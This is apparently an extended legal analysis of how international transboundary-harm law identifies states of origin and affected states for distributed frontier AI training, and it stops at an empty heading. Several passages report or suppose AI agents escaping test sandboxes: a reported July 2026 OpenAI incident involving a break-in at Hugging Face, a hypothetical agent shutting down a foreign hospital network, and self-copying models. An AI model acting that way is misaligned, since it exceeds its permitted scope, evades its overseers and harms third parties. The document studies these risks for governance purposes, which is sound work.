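# Identifying the state of origin and the affected states for globally distributed AI development

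## The duty to warn other states and the roles it assigns

Under international law, a state that allows a dangerous activity on its territory must find out whether the activity could harm other states, take reasonable steps to prevent that harm, and warn those states in time. Governments, courts and arbitrators worked out these duties over several decades, mostly in disputes about smelter fumes, shared rivers and chemical spills. Some lawyers now apply them to artificial intelligence. The hardest case is frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, which a few companies train in very large data centres.

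Suppose a government learns that a company is about to train a model that could help its users break into power grids. The company may have its head office in California, rent a data centre in the Gulf that runs on chips from Taiwan, and serve customers in Nairobi and Jakarta. An official has to identify the state of origin and the affected states before saying which state must warn which others.

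### The roles

The standard text is a set of nineteen articles that the International Law Commission (2001), the body of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations General Assembly, adopted together with a long commentary. Lawyers call them the ILC articles. Article 2 defines the roles:

- The **state of origin** is the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the hazardous activity.
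- A **state likely to be affected** (an "affected state", for short) is one that faces a risk of significant harm in its territory or in another place under its jurisdiction or control, such as a ship at sea. There may be many, and they need not border the state of origin.
- The **states concerned** are the state of origin and the affected states together.

The word "plans" matters here. A state can become a state of origin before anyone has switched on a machine.

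Territory, jurisdiction and control can each make a state the state of origin. The territorial link applies when the activity happens on the state's land, and the Commission let this link prevail where several states claim authority. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to regulate an activity, which can extend beyond its borders, as it does over ships that fly its flag on the high seas. Control is power that a state exercises in fact without a recognised legal title. The Commission gives the example of South Africa's occupation of Namibia, which the International Court of Justice found illegal while still holding South Africa to its duties towards other states.

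These duties apply only when the risk is great enough. The Commission included both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but it need not reach "serious" or "substantial". Harm can be to people, property or the environment, but it must result from the activity's physical consequences, a condition that is awkward to apply to software.

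### From assessment to decision

Private companies carry out most hazardous activities, so the Commission built the procedure around a permit. The state of origin must require its own prior authorisation, and before granting it the state goes through these steps:

1. It makes sure that someone has assessed the possible harm to other states. Operators normally do this work themselves under official guidelines, but the state answers for the conclusions.
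2. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state notifies the affected states. It sends them the assessment and the available technical information behind it, meaning the analysis as well as the raw data.
3. It holds back its decision until they reply, for up to six months.
4. If any of the states concerned asks for consultations, they negotiate in good faith over preventive measures, on a timetable they agree at the start.
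5. It decides. If the talks have failed it may still authorise the activity, but it has to take the affected states' interests into account.

Pemmaraju (2023), who saw the draft articles to completion as the Commission's special rapporteur, states explicitly in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the state of origin does not need the consent of affected states. The Commission weighed the fact that the activities are lawful and often important to the host state's economy against the unfairness of exposing other countries to the risk without consulting them. Under the resulting compromise, an affected state receives information, some time to study it, and a hearing that must not be a mere formality.

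The later duties depend on the first step, which is assessing the risk. In 2015 the International Court of Justice decided two cases about the San Juan River, which runs along part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had dredged the river, but the Court saw no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica and concluded that Nicaragua had no duty to carry out an impact assessment, to notify or to consult. Costa Rica had built a road along the river without first assessing its effects, and the Court found it in breach for that omission, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A state that assesses an AI project badly may therefore warn nobody, and may sincerely believe that it had no duty to.

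Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the states concerned must keep exchanging relevant information once the activity has begun, and the state of origin must report an emergency without delay. AI companies' lawyers would probably turn first to Article 14, which allows the state of origin to withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much information as it can. Much of what a neighbouring state would want to know about a frontier model, such as the training methods and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, could fall into one of these categories.

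### How far the rules bind

The ILC articles are not a treaty. The Commission drafted them as a framework convention, but the General Assembly took note of them without adopting a convention and has returned to the subject every few years since. In November 2022 the Assembly's legal committee agreed a draft resolution without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, 2022). The committee commended the articles to governments "once again", invited more comments on whether to turn them into a convention, and put the item on the provisional agenda of the eighty-second session, which opens in 2027. A resolution by the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, still calls them "Draft Articles".

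The duty of prevention behind the articles has a firmer legal basis. It is custom, a general practice that states accept as law, so it binds them without a signature. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of climate change* (2025) lists the duty to prevent significant environmental harm among the most directly relevant customary rules. Pemmaraju argues that judges have also confirmed the parts of the procedure, including prior authorisation, risk assessment, notification and consultation. He is hardly neutral about the success of his own draft, but the San Juan judgment does support him on assessment and on the link between assessment and warning. The six-month limit looks weaker because the drafters chose the figure, and a government that never accepted it could reasonably refuse to be bound by it.

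The customary rule is best established for environmental harm, and it is less clear how far it covers AI harms such as a hacked power grid. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that even without a treaty, a state already owes due diligence and notification for any AI system that threatens other countries, whether the system pollutes a river or seizes military assets. Pemmaraju is more careful and writes that the duties "could progressively be extended" beyond hazardous activities to fields such as cybersecurity. An adviser who relies on custom for AI should acknowledge that the argument rests partly on analogy.

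The two also differ on timing. Chesterman, citing the article on emergencies, says a state owes notification if the harm occurs. Under article 8, the state must give the first warning before it authorises the activity. The earlier warning is more useful for a model that might escape its developer's control or that users might copy within hours of release.

A treaty could settle the matter by naming the state of origin for AI, but none in force in October 2026 appears to do so. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Council as saying that the convention covers "the entire lifecycle of AI systems" and is open to countries outside Europe. Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties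 promise to adopt laws or other measures at home in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, a Greek news report on the European Parliament's vote for EU ratification. These obligations govern how each state treats AI under its own laws. They do not establish which states must warn others and which must be warned, so officials still have to use the ILC definitions to determine that.

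### What counts as reasonable effort

The standard throughout is due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm. A state has broken this rule if it was careless, but not if it did what a good government would have done and the harm came anyway.

Two old disputes show that this duty requires governments to regulate adequately. In 1986 chemicals from Sandoz, a private Swiss company, polluted the Rhine, and Switzerland acknowledged to Germany that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. In the nineteenth-century Alabama arbitration, the United States accused Britain of failing in its duties as a neutral. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. On that reasoning,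 a government that hosts frontier training today could not defend itself by saying that it has no law on AI.

The International Law Commission added that a state owes more care when an activity is more dangerous. The state must keep up with scientific developments and look for hazardous activities as well as deal with those it already knows about. Risk is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer would have seen, even if the people running the project saw nothing. Poorer states may do less than rich ones, but every government must maintain a minimum of vigilance and monitoring. In a dispute over whether the state of origin did enough, that state carries more of the burden of proof than the states that complain.

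### A mill on a river and a model in a data centre

The roles are easy to assign when the activity is a factory. The River Uruguay forms the border between Uruguay and Argentina, and Uruguay authorised pulp mills there without first informing Argentina through the joint commission they had set up by treaty. Argentina took the case to the International Court of Justice. In 2010, as Pemmaraju recounts, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive ones, and it considered a declaration of the procedural breach a sufficient remedy. The parties had no need to argue about which was the state of origin and which was the affected state, because the mills stood on Uruguay's bank, Uruguay had issued the permits, and any leak would flow into water it shared with one other country.

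With AI, the activity comes in stages. In *training*, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through a model on thousands of chips, usually for weeks or months, to set the numerical parameters, called weights, that determine what the model can do. *Internal use* often follows, in which the developer's staff use the model, for instance to write code, before outsiders see it. Then the company may *offer access*, so that customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on machines the company owns or rents. Or it may *publish the weights*, after which anyone can download, run and alter the model. Each stage can take place in a different country, and a model that does little harm at one stage may do a lot at the next.

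Several parties are involved as well, and each points towards a different state.

| Party | What it does | What it is likely to know | State it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Decides how to train, test and release the model | The model's abilities and the release plans | Home state (incorporation or headquarters) |
| Operator | Runs the data centre or rents out its computing capacity | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses | Host state |
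| Chip supplier | Sells the processors | Who bought them, at least at first | Supplier state |
| User | Puts the model to work, or modifies downloaded weights | Its own purposes | Wherever the user happens to be |

In the pulp-mill case, one state hosted the site, issued the permit and had access to the facts. In distributed AI development, the host state has the data centre but may know little about what the model inside it can do. The home state may be able to question the developer's executives but has no inspectors at the data centre.

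The Commission faced an earlier version of this difficulty. In 1984 gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, that the American company Union Carbide controlled. The victims were in India, so no state owed another a warning. But the disaster led developing countries to ask whether a state should answer for risks on its territory when a foreign multinational managed them and the state had no means of finding out what they were. In 1989 Julio Barboza, then special rapporteur, proposed that the duties should apply only if the state of origin knew of the activity or had means of knowing. He later reversed this, so that the state would be presumed to have that knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise, and many developing countries were unhappy with the change. Under the 2001 commentary, the duties apply if the state knew or should have known of the risk. It is still unclear how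 much a small host state should know about a foreign company's training run.

Chesterman wrote that AI systems capable of causing harm will not stay within one jurisdiction, and that "it may be impossible to link them to a specific jurisdiction at all". If he is right, there may be systems for which no state owes the warning, and the ILC procedure would never start for them.

The claim covers two different situations. In the first, a link to some state exists but nobody can find it, because the company has hidden its work or the trail runs through too many servers. Chesterman treats the attribution of conduct as a practical difficulty of this kind, familiar from cybercrime, and suggests that states could insist that the conduct of every AI system remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one of them. In the second situation, no link exists. This is hard to reconcile with the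 ILC definition, which requires only one of three links, because every computer is located somewhere. A frontier training run in particular needs buildings, a great deal of electricity and a paying customer. Chesterman's description fits copies of published weights running on private machines in dozens of countries much better. He was also writing in 2021 about AI systems in general, so the claim needs to be tested separately for each stage of development. For large training runs, having too many candidate states seems a more likely problem than having none.

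## Deciding which activity carries the risk

An official has to identify the hazardous activity before looking for the state of origin. This question didn't arise for the pulp mills on the River Uruguay, because the mills did one thing in one place. But "developing a frontier model" covers several activities, and the state of origin can depend on which one carries the risk.

Suppose the company with the California head office trains its model in the Gulf, tests it on servers in Canada, sells access through a data centre in Ireland, and publishes the weights a year later. If the danger is that the model breaks out of a test, the territorial link is to Canada, and the training in the Gulf may have endangered nobody. If the danger is that customers will use the model to attack power grids, the activity to examine is the service run from Ireland.

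The International Law Commission (ILC) gave reasons that favour treating these stages as separate activities. It declined to attach a list of hazardous activities to its articles, partly because technology would soon make the list out of date and partly because the risk depends mostly on how, where and for what purpose someone carries out an activity. The same model weights, for example, are far less dangerous on a disconnected disk than on a public download page. A government could still object that the stages are one activity, because the company plans them together and the ILC definition of a state of origin covers planning. It could also reasonably worry that separating them would let each state pass the duty along by claiming that the real danger lies in the next stage.

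Article 6 fits this reading too. A state must require fresh permission for any major change to a hazardous activity, and for any plan that would turn a harmless activity into a hazardous one. The Commission's examples include adding production capacity and changing the direction of a runway. Moving a model from internal tests to public access is at least as big a change. It makes sense to separate the activities when identifying the state of origin, but the assessment before training should cover whatever the developer already plans to do with the finished model.

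The table adds storage to the four stages of development, because a thief can copy the weights at any time after training.

| Activity | Typical location | Path to harm | Last moment at which notice helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One or a few large data centres, often far from the developer's staff | The model gains a dangerous ability, or acts on outside systems if it has a network connection | When tests first show the ability, before anyone connects the model or puts it to use |
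| Storing the weights | Wherever the developer keeps copies and backups | A thief copies the weights and runs them elsewhere | Before the theft; after it, only until the thief has a working copy |
| Internal use | The developer's own or rented servers | An agent escapes a test or exceeds its instructions | Before the test or task begins |
| Offering access | Data centres in several countries, with users anywhere | A customer misuses the model, or it malfunctions while working for one | Before launch, though later notice still helps because the company can cut off access |
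| Publishing the weights | An upload from anywhere to a hosting platform, then copies worldwide | Anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model | Before the upload |

Internal use is easy to overlook because no outsider has access to the model yet. When OpenAI's models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI learned of it only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. A developer that finds out this late cannot alert its government in time, so it has to give notice of a dangerous test before running it.

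Even less can be done after publication, since nobody can recall the copies. The main remedy left is compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers have neglected compensation for AI harms, and looks for models in nuclear liability and vaccine-injury schemes. Such schemes would be useful, but the Commission preferred prevention because compensation often cannot restore what people had before.

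### The physical-consequences requirement

After picking out an activity, the official has to check that the ILC articles cover it. Article 1 limits them to activities that risk significant cross-border harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission left out harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies to keep the topic manageable. For example, if a central bank raises interest rates and a neighbouring country's currency collapses, the bank's government does not owe that country an impact assessment under these articles.

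In paragraphs 18 and 19 of its June 2001 commentary on article 1, the Commission said that the activity must itself have a physical quality, and that the harm must follow from that quality "in response to a natural law" rather than from an intervening policy decision.

The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons. If a state keeps a depot full of artillery shells near a border, the neighbouring state may fear that it will fire them. The articles do not cover that danger, because it depends on a government deciding to use force, and storing shells does not bring that decision about. The neighbour may also fear that the depot will catch fire and explode. The articles do cover this danger, because the explosive properties of the shells are enough to cause it without anyone's decision.

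The articles therefore cover the same depot for one path to harm but not for another. The useful question for an adviser is how a particular activity would lead to a particular harm, and whether someone would have to make a new decision along the way. Asking whether "AI" in general has physical consequences doesn't help.

AI easily passes part of the test because a data centre is a physical facility that consumes electricity and gives off heat. But if AI brought down a foreign power grid, the harm would travel as data, and it is unsettled whether a signal that makes a distant computer malfunction counts as a physical consequence. The Commission conceded that it could not forecast all future forms of transboundary harm. That helps a state argue for new kinds of damage, but it does not remove the requirement of a physical link.

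### An agent that does damage unprompted

An *agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. Suppose a developer is testing an agent in a sealed environment and, without being told to, the agent gets onto the internet and shuts down a hospital network abroad.

This is the AI case most like the exploding depot. The damage to the hospital came from the way the system works once it is running, not from any government's or person's choice to attack. Even the agent's apparent "choice" is a calculation that chips perform on its weights and inputs. The developer did decide to run the test and leave a gap in the barrier, but those decisions are part of the activity, much like a decision to store shells next to a boiler.

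The case against coverage starts from the words "natural law". Explosives work through chemistry, whereas the agent's success depended on a flaw that a programmer had left in the hospital's software. Many intrusions also end with copied files or stolen passwords and no physical damage. The Commission also wanted the harm to be measurable by factual and objective standards, which is straightforward for a hospital closure but much harder for a leaked password.

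How far an official relies on the articles should depend on what the intrusion could cause. If it could plausibly cause a blackout or a failure of medical equipment, the argument for coverage is good enough that a cautious state should assess the risk and notify the states that may be affected. If the worst likely result is a data leak, the articles are a weak basis for doing either.

### A person who misuses a model

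Suppose the model works as intended, and a customer uses its answers to break into the control system of a foreign dam. This is like someone firing the shells from the depot. The dam would have been safe if the customer had not decided to attack it, which the developer's terms of use probably forbid. Most government lawyers would probably conclude on that basis alone that the articles do not apply.

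The best reply is that a subscriber who uses a model to commit a crime is not making state policy. The Commission was explaining why it had left out harm from state policies, and its example is a decision to use weapons in war. A company that serves millions of people can also expect some of them to misuse its model, and may be able to estimate how often, as a chemical company estimates leaks.

The reply does not meet the natural-law requirement, because a crime remains a human choice even when the total number of crimes is predictable. It would also cover far too many activities. A state that exports cars can be sure that some drivers will use them in robberies, but nobody thinks it must notify the importing countries.

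Many people who work on AI governance do want misuse covered. ICT4Peace (2026) lists the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm alongside loss of control, and calls both "inherently transboundary risks". However, the paper proposes a new binding agreement to deal with them. That gives states a reason to negotiate a rule on misuse, but it does little to help an official argue that the 2001 articles already contain one.

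### A stolen model

A thief might copy a model's weights from a data centre in one state and run them in another. This time two human decisions come between the activity and the harm, one to steal the model and one to use it. The risk the Commission accepted came from the explosive properties of the materials, so even a badly guarded arsenal would seem to fall outside the articles if thieves took its rifles and fired them over the border. Weights on a disk have no explosive properties, so their theft and use would seem to fall outside the articles too.

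To bring theft within the articles, an affected state would have to argue that storage is the hazardous activity. On this view, the developer keeps something dangerous that a thief can copy without removing the original, and theft is a failure of containment, like a leak. A permit could therefore require strong security. The comparison with a leak is weaker for model weights than for viruses stored in a laboratory, because a burglar who drops a vial may start an outbreak by accident, while stolen weights have no effect until someone runs them.

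The result changes if the model copies itself out of the data centre, because there is then no thief and the case becomes one of an unprompted agent. It also changes if the thief runs the stolen copy as an agent and loses control of it. Running that copy is a new activity, and the state where the thief runs it can also be a state of origin. Responsibility for copies that others have altered is a separate problem, most acute for published weights.

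### Wider duties of due diligence

The ILC articles deal poorly with misuse and theft, so a state that wants to be warned about either needs another legal basis. In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) find two such bases, both duties under customary international law. They wrote the chapter in July 2021 and discuss disinformation, facial recognition and autonomous weapons rather than frontier agents, but they argue that the duties apply to any technology.

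One duty comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which Britain brought against Albania after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. "Knowingly" includes what the state should have known, and the acts may be those of private persons, so the rule can cover the customer's attack on the dam. The rule may not point to the same state as the ILC articles, because it depends on the territory from which the act comes. With a hosted model, that could be the country where the user is as well as the one where the servers are.

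The other is the no-harm rule, the customary rule on which the ILC articles build. Coco and Dias accept that the articles concern physical effects, but they argue that the customary rule extends to at least some non-physical harm. Their evidence from state practice includes revenue lost after a boundary was drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's rapporteur on the subject in 1983, who denied any intention to limit the topic to ecology.

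This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Anxiety about nuclear damage still arises from a physical hazard. In the quoted sentence, Quentin-Baxter treated ecological questions as a subcategory of "the physical uses of territory", which suggests that he took the physical element for granted. The argument may still be right, but a foreign ministry should not expect it to persuade a reluctant government.

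Timing is another difficulty. Coco and Dias argue that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty only when the unlawful act takes place, and the no-harm rule only when harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. If they are right, neither gives another state much basis for objecting beforehand. By contrast, they class the duty to carry out an impact assessment as a duty to deliver a specific result, and Costa Rica breached it in the San Juan River dispute without any proof of significant harm. A state that wants to object before a model is released should therefore rely on the missing assessment.

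Some lawyers would reject the starting point. Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a general principle of law, an obligation in its own right, or a standard of behaviour. Finland, France and the Netherlands have each called it both a principle and an obligation when writing about cyberspace. If it is only a standard, it works like the word "carefully" in an instruction, which describes how to do a task but does not assign one. A critic who holds this view can deny that a state owes other countries care over AI merely because AI is dangerous. On this view, the complaining state must name a rule that already binds the other state. Other critics accept the no-harm rule but apply it only to the environment.

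Coco and Dias concede the first of these points and build on it. They describe due diligence as a standard found in a "patchwork" of separate obligations, and argue that enough of those obligations apply to AI. They answer critics who see only an environmental rule by pointing out that states invoked due diligence in disputes over weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda long before the environment became a global concern. The patchwork is easier to defend than a single general duty, but it has gaps and may not cover a new kind of harm.

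For military models, the duty of states to ensure respect for the laws of war also matters, and it binds them even in peacetime. Coco and Dias apply it to any state that develops, buys, sells or transfers AI that may end up in an armed conflict. Because so many states have this duty, it is of little help in identifying a state of origin.

An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, sets out a broad version of the duty for AI agents. Under this version, states would have to try to prevent harm abroad from agents that they allow others to develop or deploy on their territory, whether the cause is malfunction or misuse. International law "arguably" imposes this duty, in the article's word, so an official who relies on it should be prepared for others to dispute it.

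### The right to life and precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states are already obliged to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They avoid the physical-consequences problem by relying on the precautionary principle and human rights law.

They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a state may not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage because full scientific certainty is lacking. The principle comes from environmental law, but they argue it now extends to public health and to dangerous technologies in general. It suits their purpose because experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity.

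Druzin and colleagues then apply the principle through the right to life, which requires a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a person. According to a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the duty also covers victims abroad if the activity originates in the state's territory or under its authority or effective control.

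If both steps hold, states must license and supervise dangerous AI work much as they would a reservoir above a town. The European Court has included security among the things a state must regulate in such cases, so the duty could cover theft of model weights as well as accidents.

Both steps are open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule, and that at least one scholar limits it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove their models are safe, but in the pulp-mills case the International Court of Justice declined to let precaution reverse the burden of proof. An older line of European cases also requires a "real and immediate risk" to the life of particular people, which speculation about future models would hardly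 satisfy.

Even if the human rights argument were fully accepted, it would have two practical limits. Human rights law binds states, not companies, so the developer has no duty until its government regulates it. The argument also concerns threats to life, which makes it a poor basis for complaints about financial harm such as theft from a bank.

The nearest authority Druzin and colleagues cite for a duty to warn is the MOX Plant case of 2001. Ireland feared pollution from a British nuclear fuel plant, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about the risks. That comes close to notification, but both governments already knew which states and which plant were involved. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation to later work. Their argument gives a state good reasons to control frontier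 AI at home but much less guidance on which other states it must notify.

### When the danger appears during the work

All these duties are simplest to apply when someone sees the risk before the activity begins. With AI that will often not happen, because developers find out what a model can do by training and then testing it. The Commission explained that the articles also apply when a risk is discovered later. For example, an earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, or new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in a structure thought to be sound. Continuing to operate the reservoir or structure is then a hazardous activity.

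Suppose a government lets a company train what looks like an ordinary programming assistant. Six weeks into the run, engineers test a saved copy and discover that it can find unknown flaws in the software that controls power stations. The building, chips and owner have not changed, but the state of origin now needs a new assessment and, if that shows a risk of significant harm, must notify the affected states. The original permit does not excuse it from these duties. Because the duty to identify hazardous activities is continuous, a careful government would write regular tests into the permit and require the company to report the results.

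It is less clear whether the company must stop training in the meantime. Affected states have up to six months to reply under article 8, which is longer than many training runs last. For activities that were under way before a state adopted the rules, the Commission let that state decide whether work should stop while the operator sought permission. Applying this to a discovery in the middle of a training run is an analogy, but a reasonable one. If the state treats the activities separately, it can let training continue but forbid network access, outside customers and publication until the affected states have had time to reply.

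The informed-observer test depends on what such an observer knew or should have known when the activity took place. Harm does not by itself prove that there was a risk, and a state of origin does not answer for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. But the developer's own surprise is no excuse. Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not anticipated the escape of its models in July 2026. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo says that proving such an incident foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was talking about lawsuits in American courts, but an informed observer in international law would also know about the incident.

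It is harder to decide how specific the knowledge must be. Coco and Dias reason that AI is known to fail in situations it wasn't trained for, so a state should have known of any harm that follows from such use. Taken literally, this makes harm foreseeable from almost any AI product used in unfamiliar conditions, and only the requirement of *significant* harm would limit the duty. Very general fears, by contrast, are too vague to act on. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war, but an official cannot tell from this which training run needs a permit.

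The Commission expected governments to pick out activities for assessment by their visible features, such as the energy source a factory uses, the dangerous substances it handles or its distance from the border. For AI, the obvious counterparts are the computing power used to train a model and the abilities it shows in tests, which ICT4Peace combines in the threshold for its proposed agreement. A state that hosts a training run above such a threshold and never asks for the test results will find it hard to argue that it could not have known of the danger.

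## Finding out where training happens and who runs it

A government can ask for a model's test results only if it knows that someone is training the model and which company to ask. To identify the state of origin, an official needs five facts about a training run:

- where each data centre is
- which company operates it
- which company is developing the model, and where it has its headquarters
- who can start and stop the run
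- where the chips came from

Public sources rarely supply all five, and a mistake about one of them can send the official to the wrong government.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a developer headquartered in China wants to train a frontier model. It rents a cluster of chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company, which runs the data centre. An American company designed the chips and a Taiwanese company made them. The developer's engineers start and supervise the run remotely from China. After training, the developer sells access to users worldwide and later publishes the weights.

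The evidence is spread across five governments. Malaysia's planning and energy authorities dealt with the building. Singapore has the operator's company filings, and Chinese officials can question the people who know what the model can do. The United States may have export records for the chips, and Taiwan can ask the chip manufacturer about deliveries. A sixth government that fears an attack on its power grid has only what the others publish or agree to share.

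### The records and their weaknesses

| Fact | Records to look for | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location of each data centre | Planning permits, applications for grid power, company announcements | The project may never open, or the run may use other sites as well |
| Operator | Company reports, regulatory filings, leases | One company may own the building, another may run it, and a third may rent out the chips |
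| Developer and its headquarters | Company registers, cloud contracts, the developer's technical reports | A subsidiary in a third country may have signed the contract |
| Who can start and stop the run | Cloud contracts, lists of staff with access, logs of commands | A right to suspend a customer does not show that anyone could use it in time |
| Origin of the chips | Invoices, export licences, customs records, equipment inventories | Design, manufacture, assembly and resale may take place in four different countries |

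Permits and company reports are often public. Cloud contracts, access lists and logs are usually private, so a government with authority over one of the companies has to demand them, and other governments have to ask that government for them. Even a public filing may not show which country a data centre is in, because a large company can report its spending on data centres as one figure for a whole region.

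Electricity demand is the best early clue to where training will happen. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the needs of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which would supply about 80,000 households. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a study of possible sites in the United States, the research institute Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. The power company may therefore know about a data centre years before anyone trains a model there.

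The lack of a request for grid power proves little, because a data centre can run on off-grid power, as xAI's Colossus did in its first stages. A permit also describes the building but seldom its tenants. In the invented case, Malaysia could have approved the data centre two years before the Chinese developer rented any of it.

Several parties can usually stop a training run. In the invented example, the engineers in China can halt the run with a command. The Singapore operator can close the customer's account or switch off the machines, but it may see no reason to act because it may not know what the model can do. Malaysia can order the operator to act. An official should list these powers separately and note how long each would take to use, since the ILC definition distinguishes control in fact from legal authority.

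It also matters who holds saved copies of the model. If the developer has already sent one to China, switching off the Malaysian cluster only delays the project until the developer finds other chips.

### Operators outside the United States

A data centre's location is a poor guide to its operator's nationality. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched country by country with an AI search tool, reviewed the results by hand, and used ordinary search engines and industry databases where the tool found nothing clear. For each project, they looked for the operator, the investment and about two dozen other details in news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

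US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their shares were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% by value, while companies from the host country operated 10% of projects and 11% by value.

Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the value. Some of these projects were only planned, so their operators may not have been public yet. Even so, an official who relies on public sources should expect to find no operator for about half of projects.

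The percentages by value need particular care. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. But construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and many projects did not publish a value. Some governments also deliberately under-report their computing projects, which probably makes the Chinese share too low. The standard search question was about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured state-backed schemes and the big American cloud companies.

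From these figures, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States might have some legal claim over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They took another firm's estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46%. This assumes that investment in their sample matches computing capacity in the rest of the world. They also stress that a claim to jurisdiction differs from control, which depends on enforcement and on whether companies cooperate.

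An official who uses the dataset for a particular case should watch for three things:

- **Unbuilt projects.** Sources reported delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12% of all projects and 30% of those in Malaysia, so an announcement does not show that a data centre is running.
- **Combined roles.** Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services. The Singapore company in the invented case does both, but often one company looks after the building and another controls the customers' accounts.
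- **Missing tenants.** The dataset covers operators, owners, funders and hardware suppliers, but not customers. The invented cluster would probably appear as a Malaysian project with a Singapore operator, with no trace of the Chinese developer.

The chips are less useful for telling one training run from another. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed processors in every AI project for which they had chip data. That may be changing. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips.

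Inferring where training took place from the type of chip used is risky. Business Standard also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the companies may have trained abroad, or the chips may have reached China illegally, so the official would still not know which country hosted the runs.

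### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The invented cluster in Malaysia has real counterparts. According to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report from November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were among those training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, which American rules then allowed.

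The account of where Alibaba and ByteDance trained comes from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. Neither company responded to the newspaper's questions. An unnamed data centre operator in Singapore confirmed the general pattern and called the region "an obvious choice". This is enough to justify questions from a government in the region, but not to name Malaysia as the host of any particular model, because the article mentions a boom in Singapore and Malaysia without linking a model to a site.

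According to the article, Chinese companies also may not move private data out of the country. If a client in China wants a version of the model adapted to its own data, that extra training has to happen in China, so one model can have training sites both there and abroad. Not every Chinese developer went abroad. DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and, according to people the newspaper described as familiar with the matter, trained in China.

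The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Business Standard took these figures from Nikkei Asia, so an official should look for the institute's own calculation before relying on them. A US rule due to take effect on 19 November 2026 could also make these projections wrong. The figures cover computing capacity for every purpose, and Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centres partly to serve customers outside China, so the figures do not show how much frontier training takes place abroad.

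### Distributed and decentralised training

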